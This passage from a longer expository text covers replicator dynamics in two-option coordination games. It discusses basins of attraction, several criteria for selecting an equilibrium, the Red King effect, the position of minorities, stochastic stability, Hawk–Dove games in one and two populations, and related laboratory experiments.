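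The distribution of starting shares can change these probabilities considerably. In the running example, if the row players' starting share at the opera is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, and the column players' share anything from 0% to 100%, Opera prevails with probability 75% instead of 50%. A link between the two populations' starting shares also matters. In the version with the curved boundary, if both populations always start with the same share at the opera, setting y = x in the equation for the boundary gives a threshold of 0.606. If all shares are equally likely, Opera then prevails 39% of the time instead of 35%.

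Whether the boundary has zero probability depends on the distribution of starting points. If both populations always start split exactly half and half, every start in the running example is on the boundary. This is a natural starting point for people who have no idea what to do. The equations then predict the mixed equilibrium, though chance would soon disturb it.

*Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2015) compares basin size with other criteria for selecting an equilibrium, such as risk dominance.

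Basins also depend on how people learn. Suppose that, instead of imitating, a fixed fraction of each population switches to its current best reply in each short interval. While the two populations have different best replies, the state moves in a straight line towards the corresponding mismatched corner. In the running example, the boundary is still x + y = 1, but when the column player's payoffs are 1 and 4, the Movies basin covers 77.5% of the square, compared with about 65% under imitation.

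### More than two options

The method relies on having only two variables. If each population has three options, describing it takes two shares, so there are four equations, and dividing one by another no longer eliminates the other variables.

Hofbauer finds a conserved quantity in larger games only if adding constants that don't affect anyone's choice can turn one player's payoff table into a multiple of the other's. Every game in which each player has two options satisfies this condition, as long as neither player's payoff gaps add up to zero. Larger zero-sum games and games where both players receive identical payoffs also satisfy it.

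Suppose a battle of the sexes has three events. The row player gets 3, 2 and 1 for matching at the opera, the movies and a concert, the column player gets 1, 2 and 3, and both get nothing for a mismatch. This game doesn't satisfy Hofbauer's condition, which requires the row player's three payoffs to be a fixed multiple of the column player's. That is impossible when the players rank the events differently. With two events, the condition involves only the sum of each player's payoff gaps, so ranking the events differently doesn't violate it. The replicator equations still preserve a form of volume in the three-event game, but that doesn't determine where a boundary lies.

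Zhang expects no simple formula even for the easier problem of finding where a single population with three options ends up if it starts with equal shares of each. The learning rule can also matter much more. *Basins of Attraction* constructs three-option games in which almost no starting state leads to the same equilibrium under the replicator equation as under best replies.

The boundary is easier to draw when the game gains players than when it gains options. Panageas and Piliouras study a star network, in which a central player plays a two-option coordination game with each of several neighbours. They find one conserved quantity for each neighbour. With two neighbours, the state has three dimensions, and each conserved quantity restricts it to a surface. The two surfaces through a mixed equilibrium meet in a curve, which contains all the starting states that lead to that equilibrium.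 Together these curves form the boundary between the two conventions, and an algorithm can use them to predict the outcome from any starting state.

### A test that needs only the payoffs

In *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, Hirota (2026) looks for a condition that guarantees convergence to a chosen strict equilibrium (the target) in larger games, rather than trying to find the exact boundary.

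For the row player, X is the smallest logarithm of the ratio between the target option's share and the share of any alternative. Y is the same quantity for the column player, so a large Y means that the column player rarely uses anything except the target. Given Y, F(Y) is the smallest possible payoff advantage of the row player's target option over any alternative, and X grows at a rate of at least F(Y). Likewise, Y grows at a rate of at least G(X), the column player's smallest possible advantage given X.

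If both growth rates equalled these lower limits, there would again be only two variables, and the equations would separate as before. Hirota turns the resulting conserved quantity into a score, E, with one part for each player. A player's part is positive if that player's variable is above the threshold at which the other player starts to favour the target, and negative if it is below. He proves that the populations converge to the target whenever E is positive.

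In the running example, a surplus in one group can make up for a deficit in the other. If Opera is the target and 30% of row players and 75% of column players start there, the row players are below their 60% threshold, which contributes −0.96. The column players are well above their 40% threshold, which contributes 1.37. The total is 0.41, so Opera prevails. If only 65% of column players start at Opera, their contribution falls to 0.65 and the total is −0.31, so Movies prevails.

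These totals equal H at the two starting points. At x = 0.75 and y = 0.3, H is −0.158 but E is +0.158. E therefore corrects the alternating sign of H, and in the running example a positive E always means Opera and a negative E always means Movies. Hirota proves that the test recovers the target's whole basin in every two-option coordination game. The lower limits are exact because the target has only one alternative, so the test doesn't have to allow for a worst case.

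With three or more options, a positive score guarantees convergence to the target, but a negative score leaves the outcome open. The test can still give results that are hard to see from the payoffs. One of Hirota's games adds a coordination option to rock-paper-scissors, and both players get 2 if they both choose it. At one starting point, the row player chooses it only 10% of the time and the column player 96%. Coordinating is initially the column player's worst option, so the column player chooses it less often at first. But the score is positive, so both players end up coordinating.

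To measure how much the test misses, Hirota generated 100 random games of each size, all with at least one strict pure equilibrium. In each game, he chose one such equilibrium as the target and drew 2,000 starting states. He also tried 16 variants of the test, which give the alternatives different weights, and counted a starting state as covered if it passed any of them.

| Options per player | Starts that lead to the target | Starts that pass the basic test | Starts that pass any variant |
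|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 55.9% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The target's basin is so large in the first row because that row includes games of every kind, and most random two-option games with a pure equilibrium have only one. In the simulations, none of the million starting states that passed went to a different equilibrium. But with six options, the basic test identifies only about one in 600 of the starts that lead to the target. In about 30% of the six-option cases, the simulation stopped before it settled.

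The test is more useful partway through a simulation. Every path that leads to the target eventually reaches states with a positive score, so a researcher can run the equations for a while and then apply the test. Hirota compared it with a simpler test that requires both players to be above their thresholds. With four to six options, paths typically passed the basic test in about 70% of the time they took to pass the simpler one, and passed one of the 16 variants in about 40%.

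## Predicting whose preferred outcome prevails

The boundary between the basins shows which convention a given starting point leads to, but the starting point is often unknown, so theorists have looked for criteria that select a convention from the payoffs alone. In the running example, the usual criteria all rank the two conventions equally, because swapping both the players and the options leaves the game unchanged. The criteria give different answers when one side has more at stake or adjusts faster than the other.

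### Three criteria

The oldest criterion, dating from 1988, is Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance, which selects Opera if a1·b1 is greater than a2·b2. Dividing both products by (a1 + a2)(b1 + b2) gives an equivalent condition,

(1 − x\*)(1 − y\*) > x\*y\*,

which holds exactly when x\* + y\* < 1. The left side is the area of the rectangle where both shares are above their equilibrium values, so that both populations head straight for Opera. The right side is the same area for Movies. In the running example each rectangle covers 24% of the square. From the other 52% of starts the populations set off in opposite directions, and risk dominance ignores what happens there.

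Zhang defines two criteria that take it into account. The first selects the convention that both populations reach from an even split, x = y = 1/2. The second selects the convention with the larger basin of attraction.

Zhang and Hofbauer showed that the three criteria all select the same convention when r = 1. At other speeds they can disagree, but a convention that is risk dominant and also attracts the even start always has the larger basin. This is useful because finding basin sizes usually requires numerical integration, while checking the other two criteria doesn't. When those two disagree, Zhang's calculations suggest that the convention that attracts the even start usually has the larger basin.

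### The same equilibria with a different winner

The criteria give different predictions in one of Zhang's examples. Players get 0 if they mismatch. Row players get 4 for meeting at the opera and 6 for meeting at the movies, while column players get 3.5 and 1.5. Row players therefore prefer the movies and column players prefer the opera, the reverse of the running example. The mixed equilibrium is at x\* = 0.3 and y\* = 0.6, and r = 0.5. Opera is risk dominant because 4 × 3.5 = 14 is greater than 6 × 1.5 = 9.

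If both populations start evenly split, each first moves towards its favourite, which is Movies for row players and Opera for column players. The outcome depends on which population reverses first. Row players start moving towards Opera once 60% of column players choose it, while column players start moving towards Movies once fewer than 30% of row players choose Opera. When the column players reach 60%, about 44% of row players still choose Opera, so the row players reverse direction and everyone ends up choosing Opera.

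Dividing the column player's payoffs by five, to 0.7 and 0.3, leaves the three equilibria unchanged, and Opera is still risk dominant, by 2.8 to 1.8. But r is now 0.1, so column players move much more slowly. By the time the share of row players choosing Opera falls to 30%, the column players' share has risen only to about 52%. It then starts to fall, and everyone ends up at the movies instead. The Opera basin also shrinks, from about 54% of the square to about 47%.

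The quantity that stays constant along each path gives a general rule for the even start. Each population has a score, which for the row players is

a1 ln a1 + a2 ln a2 − (a1 + a2) ln((a1 + a2)/2),

and for the column players is the same expression with b in place of a. If the populations set off in opposite directions, the one with the higher score gets the convention it was heading for. In Zhang's example the row players score 0.201. The column players score 0.411 with the larger payoffs and 0.082 with the smaller ones. The scores are equal when r is about 0.245, which is where the even start switches from Opera to Movies. The Opera basin is still slightly the larger of the two at that speed, so the basin criterion switches at a somewhat lower r.

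When the gaps are not too unequal, the score is close to (a1 − a2)²/(2(a1 + a2)). A population therefore scores high if its members care a lot about which convention prevails. Valuing company more by the same amount at both places weakens a population's position, because the sum of the gaps grows while their difference stays the same, which lowers the score.

### Can payoffs of different players be compared?

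In standard game theory, rescaling one player's utilities makes no real difference, so the switch in Zhang's example looks like a mistake. Risk dominance avoids the switch because dividing the column player's payoffs by five reduces both products by the same factor, but predictions based on the even start or the basin sizes do switch. In *Equilibrium Selection*, Hofbauer questions what payoffs mean when he introduces the replicator equations, and describes r as the ratio of the two players' payoff scales.

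The reply is that r measures relative speed, so Zhang reads r = 1 as meaning that both types of player learn at the same rate. Whether one population changes its habits five times as fast as another is a factual matter, and it would be odd if this had no effect on whose preferred outcome prevails.

If r measures speed, however, a table of utilities doesn't contain it, so someone has to measure it separately. Setting r from the table assumes that a person with twice as much at stake adapts twice as fast. That is plausible for genes and for people who copy in proportion to the payoff differences they see, but it isn't true of every kind of learning.

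If, for example, a fixed fraction of each population switches to its best reply in each short interval, the size of the payoffs does not affect the speeds. From an even start with opposed best replies, the state moves along the line x + y = 1 and reaches the risk-dominant convention whatever the value of r. In Zhang's example, that convention is Opera with either set of payoffs.

In some games, the same outcome meets all three criteria whatever the value of r. If a1 > a2 and b1 > b2, that outcome is Opera, because both populations move towards it from an even start. This can't happen in a battle of the sexes with zero mismatch payoffs, because each player then has the larger gap at their own favourite, and the favourites differ. It can happen with other mismatch payoffs. If row players in the running example get 2 at the movies even when they go alone, a1 falls from 3 to 1. Both players then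 have the larger gap at Movies, so Movies prevails for every r, although row players would still rather meet at the opera.

### When it pays to be fast

In the extreme case where population 1 adjusts far faster than population 2, it settles on its best reply before population 2 has moved, and population 2 then adapts to it. The outcome therefore depends only on the starting value of y. In the running example, Opera is the row players' best reply whenever y is above 40%, so they get their favourite outcome from 60% of starts, compared with 50% at equal speeds. Most of this gain requires a large difference in speed, since row players who adjust three times as fast get their favourite from only about 54% of starts.

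Adapting faster can also be a disadvantage. Suppose that when both players give in, so that the row player goes to the movies and the column player to the opera, each gets 2 instead of 0, perhaps because each enjoys having made the gesture. The gaps become a1 = 1, a2 = 2, b1 = 2 and b2 = 1, and row players favour Opera only when y is above two thirds. A very fast population 1 therefore reaches its preferred outcome from only a third of starting points.

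The difference comes from which choice has the higher payoff while the other population's behaviour is still mixed. If half the column players go to the opera and mismatches give a payoff of 0, a row player gets 1.5 on average from Opera and 1 from Movies, so quick learners insist on their favourite. If players instead get 2 when each goes to the other's favourite, Opera still gives 1.5 but Movies gives 2, so quick learners give in. The slower population then learns to insist on its own favourite.

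Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that when two species benefit each other, the one that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. The name contrasts with the "Red Queen", biologists' term for the idea that evolving faster is an advantage, as it is for a host trying to stay ahead of a parasite. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares the Red King effect to Thomas Schelling's advice for the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

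The Red King effect doesn't hold for every mutualism. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) gives the condition for it in Bergstrom and Lachmann's game, where the matching outcomes have payoffs of 2 and 1, a double concession gives both sides k, and the remaining mismatch gives both sides nothing. The slower side's preferred outcome has the larger basin of attraction if k is above 1, and the faster side's does if k is below 1. In the ordinary battle of the sexes k = 0, so the faster side is favored, which is the Red Queen effect.

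The outcome also depends on where the populations start. The table shows how often the running example ends at Opera, the row players' favourite, when every starting share of row players at the opera is equally likely.

| | Row players very slow | Equal speeds | Row players very fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Column players start anywhere** | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| **Column players start anywhere, and a double concession pays 2** | 67% | 50% | 33% |
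| **At most half of the column players start at the opera** | 40% | 25% | 20% |

In the last row of the table, players get zero when their choices don't match, yet learning faster still hurts the row players. The column players mostly insist on the movies at first, and row players who learn fast adapt to this before it can change. Row players who learn slowly stick with their own preference for longer, and the column players sometimes switch to it.

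### Large and small groups

Among people, one group could adapt faster than another simply because it is smaller. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) models a population with two recognisable groups, whose members meet at random and can treat insiders and outsiders differently. If the minority makes up 20% of the population, its members meet outsiders in 80% of their encounters, while majority members do so in only 20% of theirs. Behaviour towards outsiders therefore affects a minority member's payoff four times as much as a majority member's, and under the replicator dynamics the minority's behaviour towards outsiders changes correspondingly faster.

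Bruner simulated two games. In the first, two people each demand 4, 5 or 6 units of a 10-unit resource, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. When the groups were the same size, nearly 60% of runs ended with an equal split between them, and the rest were divided evenly between the two unequal outcomes. When the minority made up 1% of the population, about 62% of runs ended with the minority demanding 4 and the majority 6, and fewer than 7% ended with the reverse.

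The minority did better in the second game, the battle of the sexes. With a minority of 5%, the two groups ended up meeting at the minority's favourite place in over 64% of runs. Minority members learn quickly in both games. Their safest response to a mixed population is to ask for little in the demand game, but in the battle of the sexes it is often to go to the place they already prefer.

The effect disappears if players switch to best replies and the same fraction of each group revises in each period, because the groups then adapt equally fast. Bruner notes that it would return if the same number of people revised in each group, since this would be a larger fraction of the minority. More contact within each group doesn't remove the effect. If it reduces the minority's encounters with outsiders from 80% to 64%, it reduces the majority's from 20% to 16%, so the minority's rate is still four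 times the majority's.

O'Connor tested the demand game with a different kind of model, in which small numbers of agents remember their last few encounters and choose a best reply to them. The minority usually lost if the low demand was 3 or more, and had a slight advantage if it was 1 or 2. The payoffs against an even mix of demands help explain this. If the possible demands are 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the low demand always succeeds and yields 4.5, while the high one succeeds a third of the time and yields 1.83 on average. If they are 2, 5 and 8, the low demand yields 2 and the high one averages 2.67, so quick learners have less reason to give in.

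O'Connor also found that risk aversion makes things worse for the minority, because it increases the appeal of a small, certain gain. Risk aversion would also weaken the fast side's position in the battle of the sexes. Applying O'Connor's utility function, 3 ln(payoff + 1), to the running example turns the payoffs of 3 and 2 into 4.16 and 3.30. Very fast row players then get their favourite from 56% of starting points instead of 60%. If a double concession has a payoff of 2, they get it from 21% instead of 33%.

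Hostile or unequal starting habits had a similar effect in O'Connor's simulations. In one version, agents who had never met an outsider made the high demand with some probability and otherwise chose at random. With a low demand of 3 and a 10% minority, raising that probability increased the majority's chance of ending up with the larger share from 20% to about 85%. With a low demand of 2, the same change turned the minority's advantage into a disadvantage.

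*On the emergence of minority disadvantage* describes 14 trials with 112 participants, who were divided into groups and bargained repeatedly. Members of the minority groups ended up with less. This is some evidence for the Red King effect in the demand game, but the experiment didn't test the opposite prediction for the battle of the sexes.

### Adding mutation

Hofbauer also adds mutation to the replicator equations, so that players of each option switch to the other at a rate ε regardless of payoff. The first equation becomes

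dx/dt = x(1 − x)((a1 + a2)y − a2) + ε(1 − 2x),

and the second changes in the same way. If ε is very large, payoffs hardly matter and both populations stay near an even split. As ε falls, this rest point moves, and in almost every game it can be followed along a continuous path until ε reaches zero, where it ends at one particular equilibrium of the original game. Hofbauer reports that in two-by-two coordination games the path leads to Opera if

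√a1 + √b1 > √a2 + √b2,

and to Movies if the inequality goes the other way.

In Zhang's example, when the column player gets 3.5 and 1.5, the sums are 3.87 for Opera and 3.67 for Movies, so mutation selects Opera. When the column player gets 0.7 and 0.3, the sums are 2.84 and 3.00, so mutation selects Movies. The even start gives the same outcomes. Under mutation, the outcome switches at r ≈ 0.242, close to 0.245 for the even start. Zhang proves that when x\* and y\* are both near one half, the dividing lines for the even start and for basin size have the same slope, −√r. The square-root rule also gives this slope, which explains the agreement.

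The same approach works if players make errors in judging payoffs instead of switching at random. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player usually chooses the better option but makes more mistakes when the payoffs are close. Tracing the equilibrium as noise falls from its maximum to zero again selects a single convention. Zhang tried six forms of noise and found that the form made little difference, so the square-root rule approximates all of them well. Zhang's results corrected Theodore Turocy's earlier claim that the method always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is guaranteed only when r = 1.

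In the running example both sums are √2 + √3, so mutation selects neither convention. Instead, the rest point stays on the line x + y = 1 and moves from an even split towards the mixed equilibrium as ε falls. Mutation pulls both shares back towards one half, at a rate of 2ε, and if it is strong enough it can hold the populations at this mixed state. The mixed state becomes stable when

ε > 30 − 12√6 ≈ 0.606,

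and at that threshold it lies at about x = 0.55 and y = 0.45. Once ε exceeds 0.625 there is no other rest point, so the conventions have disappeared.

That is a very high rate of random switching. By comparison, copying at an even split moves only 12.5% of row players per unit of time. With a lower rate of 0.03, the conventions survive almost unchanged. At the opera convention, about 1% of row players and 1.5% of column players go to the movies at any time.

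### Rare errors over a very long time

These criteria all concern which convention a population reaches first. If the population can later leave that convention, another approach is to predict where it spends most of its time. In 1993, Peyton Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, proposed models of finite populations in which players choose best replies but occasionally make mistakes. Given enough time, a run of mistakes will upset any convention. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the convention that is hardest to upset, which theorists call stochastically stable.

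Suppose the running example has 100 players on each side. The easier way to upset the opera convention is for more than 40 row players to go to the movies by mistake, which makes Movies the best reply for column players. The other way requires more than 60 column players to make that mistake. Upsetting the movies convention also takes more than 40 mistakes, this time by column players, so the two conventions are equally hard to upset and tie again.

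With populations of equal size, the same count selects Opera whenever x\* + y\* < 1, the condition for risk dominance. Bøe (1997), in *Evolutionary game theory and the battle of the sexes*, extended Kandori, Mailath and Rob's analysis to two populations and reached this result for the battle of the sexes when the populations are large. In Zhang's example, upsetting Opera takes mistakes by 40% of one population, compared with 30% for Movies. Opera is therefore stable in the long run at any r, even where the even start leads to Movies and Movies has the larger basin.

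The number of mistakes needed to upset a convention changes when the two populations differ in size. With 20 row players and 100 column players in the running example, it takes more than 8 mistakes by row players to upset the opera convention and more than 12 to upset the movies convention. The larger population's favourite is therefore more durable.

Veller and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different model, in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness and mutations are very rare. For games like the battle of the sexes, where a double concession pays little, they found that a population that is slightly larger or under stronger selection does better in the short run and worse in the long run. Shorter generations help only in the short run, and mutation rates make no difference in the short or long run. The short-run results come from calculations with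 particular parameter values, while the long-run results are exact when mutations are sufficiently rare.

The payoff gaps suggest why the advantage reverses. In this model, a convention usually ends when a mutant option spreads by chance through one whole population, against selection. This happens most easily in the population that likes the convention less, because its members lose less by deviating. Strong selection in that population removes the deviants and so keeps the convention in place. Efficient adaptation therefore helps a population reach the convention it prefers but makes it harder to leave the other one.

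Long-run predictions thus depend on how mistakes are modelled. Staudigl (2011), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, analysed three standard models for two populations. One treats all mistakes as equally likely. In the other two, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, but by different amounts. Zhang notes that these two models can select different conventions in the same game. In 1996, James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed that a suitable model of mistakes can select any strict equilibrium, and argued that theorists needed better grounds for choosing a model.

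Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, studied how people adjust their choices in a repeated laboratory game. Twenty participants at a time played 200 rounds of a game in which two groups preferred different conventions and each person's payoff depended on everyone's choices. More than 92% of choices were best replies to the previous round. The other choices did not neatly fit any of the standard models. They depended on the payoff from the best reply and on the person's group, but not on the payoff from deviating. They also became less common over time. In exit surveys, some participants said they had deviated on purpose to show that they were unhappy with the current outcome.

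These findings count against using stochastic stability to predict what people will do over any ordinary period. The theory requires mistakes to continue at a steady rate, and even then the predicted outcome can take an extremely long time to appear. If 20 row players each make a mistake 5% of the time, independently, more than 8 of them will make one in the same round only about once in five million rounds. The high proportion of best replies also fits poorly with the replicator equations, which assume that people copy success gradually. If people choose best replies, the size of their payoffs is of little use in predicting how fast they change strategies.

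### Spreading from place to place

Conventions can also compete at a border. Hofbauer describes a model he developed with Vivian Hutson and Glenn Vickers in 1997, in which both populations live along a line. Individuals play against whoever is nearby, adjust according to the replicator equations and move at random, at the same rate in both populations. Suppose everyone far to the left goes to the movies and everyone far to the right goes to the opera. Behaviour is mixed at the front between them, and whichever convention advances eventually takes over the whole line.

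There is always exactly one travelling front of this kind that rises steadily from one convention to the other. When r = 1, the risk-dominant convention advances. At other speeds Hofbauer gives exact boundaries for the two extremes. If population 1 is very fast, Opera advances when

x\* < 1 − 3y\*² + 2y\*³,

and if population 2 is very fast, the condition is the same with x\* and y\* exchanged. For games that lie between these two boundaries, the result depends on r. For all other games it doesn't.

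Zhang's example falls outside the disputed region. With y\* = 0.6, the right side of the condition is 0.352, above x\* = 0.3. With the shares exchanged, it is 0.784, above 0.6. Opera therefore advances at every speed. The table compares the criteria for both versions of the example, in which row players prefer the movies.

| Criterion | Column player gets 3.5 and 1.5 (r = 0.5) | Column player gets 0.7 and 0.3 (r = 0.1) |
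|---|---|---|
| **Risk dominance** | Opera | Opera |
| **Even start** | Opera | Movies |
| **Larger basin** | Opera | Movies |
| **Vanishing mutation** | Opera | Movies |
| **Rare, equally likely mistakes** | Opera | Opera |
| **Travelling front** | Opera | Opera |

With r = 0.1, a well-mixed population that starts evenly split will settle on the movies. But if a large enough neighbouring region already goes to the opera, that convention can spread and replace the movies.

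In the running example, the front's movement depends on the two populations' relative speeds. At equal speeds the front stands still, and opera-goers and film-goers can coexist indefinitely. If row players are much faster, the right side of the condition is 0.648, which exceeds x\* = 0.6, so Opera advances. If column players are much faster, Movies advances. When mismatches have zero payoff, the faster population therefore gets its preferred outcome at the border too.

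## Choosing between one population and two

The equations so far put row players and column players in separate populations, but many real groups have no such division. For example, two friends who live at opposite ends of a city may each want to meet near home, but neither is distinctly the row player. When such players form a single population with the same payoffs, the mixed equilibrium becomes stable.

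### Insisting and conceding

Opera is the row player's favourite and Movies is the column player's, so naming the choices after the events hides a symmetry. Call it "insisting" when players choose their own favourite and "conceding" when they choose the other player's. The running example then looks like this:

| | Column player: insist | Column player: concede |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: insist** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
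| **Row player: concede** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

A player's payoff now depends on the two choices but not on the player's role, so the game is symmetric. At both conventions, one side insists and the other concedes.

Hawk–Dove has the same structure. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to study animals in conflict over a resource. A hawk fights for the resource and a dove backs down. If the resource is worth v and a fight causes harm c > v, a hawk gets v against a dove, who gets 0. Two doves get v/2 each, and two hawks get (v − c)/2 each, which is negative. Each player's best reply is therefore the opposite of the other's strategy. In the mixed equilibrium, each player is a hawk with probability v/c.

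The games differ only in that two doves share the resource, whereas two people who both concede end up alone at the wrong events. This difference does not affect the replicator equations. Suppose that in the running example we add 4 to whatever a player gets against someone who concedes. Insisting against a conceder then pays 7 and a double concession pays 4 each, while conceding to an insister still pays 2 and a clash still pays 0. This is a true Hawk–Dove game, but its equations are the same as before, because the bonus depends only on the opponent's choice and a player cannot gain it by switching.

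### One population without roles

Suppose that everyone belongs to one population and meets the others at random, and that nobody can tell who is in which seat. Let z be the share that insists. Insisting pays 3(1 − z) on average and conceding pays 2z, so the single-population equation becomes

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(3(1 − z) − 2z) = z(1 − z)(3 − 5z).

The share of the population that insists, z, rises whenever it is below 3/5 and falls whenever it is above. If half the population insists, z rises at a rate of 0.125, and if 80% insist, it falls at a rate of 0.16. Every population that starts with both options in use therefore approaches z = 3/5. Near that state, a disturbance shrinks exponentially at a rate of 1.2, halving about every 0.58 units of time.

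People behave here as they do at the mixed equilibrium of the two-population game, where 60% of each side choose their own favourite, but this state is stable rather than a saddle. It is also an evolutionarily stable strategy. A mutant who always insists on their own favourite earns 1.2 against residents, the same as residents earn against each other. Against another such mutant, however, the mutant earns 0, while a resident would earn 0.8.

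At the stable state, two people still meet only 48% of the time, and no value of z would raise this above 50%, because the probability of meeting is 2z(1 − z). The average payoff in a single population is therefore at most 1.25, compared with 2.5 at a convention.

### What a role changes

With two populations, let z₁ be the share of row players who insist and z₂ the share of column players. In the earlier notation, z₁ = x and z₂ = 1 − y, so

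dz₁/dt = z₁(1 − z₁)(3 − 5z₂)

dz₂/dt = z₂(1 − z₂)(3 − 5z₁).

If the two shares start equal, they stay equal, and both equations reduce to the one for a single population. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) describes the one-population model as play restricted to the path that leads into the saddle. In the running example, this path is the line x + y = 1, the boundary between the two basins. The populations can leave this line only if the two groups come to behave differently, which can't happen in a single population because it has no separate groups.

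Suppose 61% of row players and 59% of column players insist. With two populations, this difference grows, as it did near the saddle, until one side always insists and the other always concedes. If the same people formed one population, everyone would face 60% insisters and nobody would have a reason to change.

People who mix freely can achieve the same separation if they can see a cue, even an arbitrary one, that assigns them opposite roles. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination, Co-operation and Perceptions of Fairness*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) had 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney, play Hawk–Dove for money. In some sessions, everyone drew a red or blue card from a shuffled pack and learned their opponent's colour before each round. Sixteen of these sessions began with 32 rounds of Hawk–Dove, and in 15 of them a convention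 formed after about 16 rounds on average, in which one colour insisted and the other conceded whenever the two met.

A cue doesn't always lead to a convention. In eight other sessions with coloured cards, players first played a version of the game with a third, cooperative option, and only one session developed a convention in that version. The one-population model was also inaccurate when players had no colours. With these payoffs, one third of choices should have been hawkish, but about half were, including the early rounds.

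In separate experiments with a game like the battle of the sexes, Varoufakis found that being the row or column player could itself serve as the cue. Play tended strongly towards the equilibrium that favoured the row players. The replicator equations do not explain this in the running example, where the payoffs are symmetric between the two sides. Possession is another natural cue. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which possession led only to the convention where the possessor insists and the other player concedes. Players coordinated best when the possessor had earned the position.

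### People who hold both roles

Separate populations suit predators and prey, because a fox never takes the role of a rabbit. But an animal that owns a territory today may intrude on another animal's tomorrow, so Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, studied a single population whose members carry one strategy for each role.

In the running example, this gives four types of people. Some always choose Opera, so they insist as row players and concede as column players. Some always choose Movies and do the reverse. Some insist in both roles, and the rest concede in both.

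Let A be the share of people who always choose Opera and B the share who always choose Movies. If everyone is equally likely to play either role, the Opera type's average payoff exceeds the Movies type's by 2.5(A − B). Whichever of the two is more common at the start therefore keeps growing relative to the other and eventually takes over the whole population.

This can take a while to show. Suppose that 30% of people always choose Opera, 25% always choose Movies, 25% always insist and 20% always concede. Those who always insist earn the most at first, averaging 1.425, compared with 1.3 for the Opera type. Their success raises the share of row players who choose Opera. Once that share passes 60%, column players do better by conceding, and the Opera type overtakes the other types.

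Gaunersdorfer and colleagues found that almost every starting state in games like this leads to one of two opposite types. Among animals, the type biologists call "bourgeois" fights for a territory it owns and retreats from one it doesn't. The other type does the opposite.

The link with two populations is close but not exact. The ratio of AB to the product of the other two types' shares stays constant over time. If this ratio is 1, a person's choice in one seat is independent of their choice in the other, and x and y follow the two-population equations apart from a change of speed. At other values the paths differ but still lead to the same two conventions. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues also showed that genetic recombination, which reshuffles the two instructions from one generation to the next, drives the ratio to 1.

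### Groups that also meet their own members

*Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games* (Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2016) models the cases between one population and two. In an example it takes from the economist George Mailath, traders may bargain with neighbours from their own village on most days and with visitors from another village on others. A number κ, between 0 and 1, gives the weight of encounters with the other group. Each person makes the same choice in every encounter, perhaps because they can't tell who is a visitor. A firm might treat all its partners the same way because it can't change its incentive scheme from one to the next.

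With the running example's payoffs, the equation for the first group is

dz₁/dt = z₁(1 − z₁)(3 − 5[(1 − κ)z₁ + κz₂]),

and the equation for the second group exchanges z₁ and z₂. Near the mixed state, a deviation that the two groups share shrinks at a rate of 1.2, whatever the value of κ. A difference between the groups grows at a rate of 1.2(2κ − 1), which is negative if κ is below one half. Extra insisters in one group discourage insisting both in their own group and in the other. If most encounters are within the group, they discourage their own side more, and the difference disappears.

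| Weight of encounters with the other group | Stable outcome in the running example |
|---|---|
| κ below 0.5 | 60% of each group insist |
| κ between 0.5 and 0.6 | Everyone in one group insists, and the other group is mixed |
| κ above 0.6 | Everyone in one group insists, and everyone in the other concedes |

The middle outcome occurs with neither one population nor two. In the middle outcome at κ = 0.55, one group always insists, and about 11% of the other group does too. The second group can't all concede, because 45% of its encounters would then be with other conceders, and a member who insisted would do better. In general, the upper cutoff of the middle range is the larger of v/c and 1 − v/c, so the range disappears when the mixed equilibrium is an even split.

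The cutoffs apply only if people treat everyone alike. In Bruner's model of minorities, members of each group can tell insiders from outsiders. Encounters between groups, even rare ones, are then a separate game with its own convention.

### Early experiments

*Equilibrium in evolutionary games* (Friedman, 1996) reports 26 sessions with 6 to 24 players, who chose simultaneously over runs of 10 to 16 rounds. Some treatments matched each player with one random opponent per round, while others paid each player the average payoff against all possible opponents.

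Play converged to within two players of the mixed equilibrium in almost seven eighths of the one-population Hawk–Dove cases, but to within one player in fewer than a third. This is only moderate support for the theory, since two players out of 12 is 17 percentage points. The two-population results went against the theory. Play stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81% of cases and came within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14%.

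The runs may have been too short. Bouchez and Friedman (2000), in *Equilibrium Convergence in Normal Form Games*, looked at more than 300 runs of various games. In coordination games, play sometimes seemed to have settled at an unstable mixed equilibrium, but on closer inspection many of these cases looked like slow movement away from it.

They also tested a one-population game with hawk, dove and bourgeois options. They divided each run into halves and counted play as loosely settled if it varied by fewer than two players on average. Play was loosely settled in 41 of 46 half-runs, but nearly everyone chose bourgeois, the stable equilibrium, in only eight. None settled at the unstable equilibrium, a mixture of hawks and doves. The evidence favours the stable equilibrium, but much of the play settled at neither.

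### Hawk–Dove in continuous time

Oprea and colleagues gave play more time to develop by letting people switch whenever they liked. They ran eight sessions, seven with 12 students and one with 10, and each session had 20 periods of 120 seconds. Two hawks earned 0 each, and two doves earned 9 each. When a hawk met a dove, the hawk earned 15 and the dove earned 3. Payoffs accumulated continuously, and the screen showed each player their current payoff and the average choice of their opponents.

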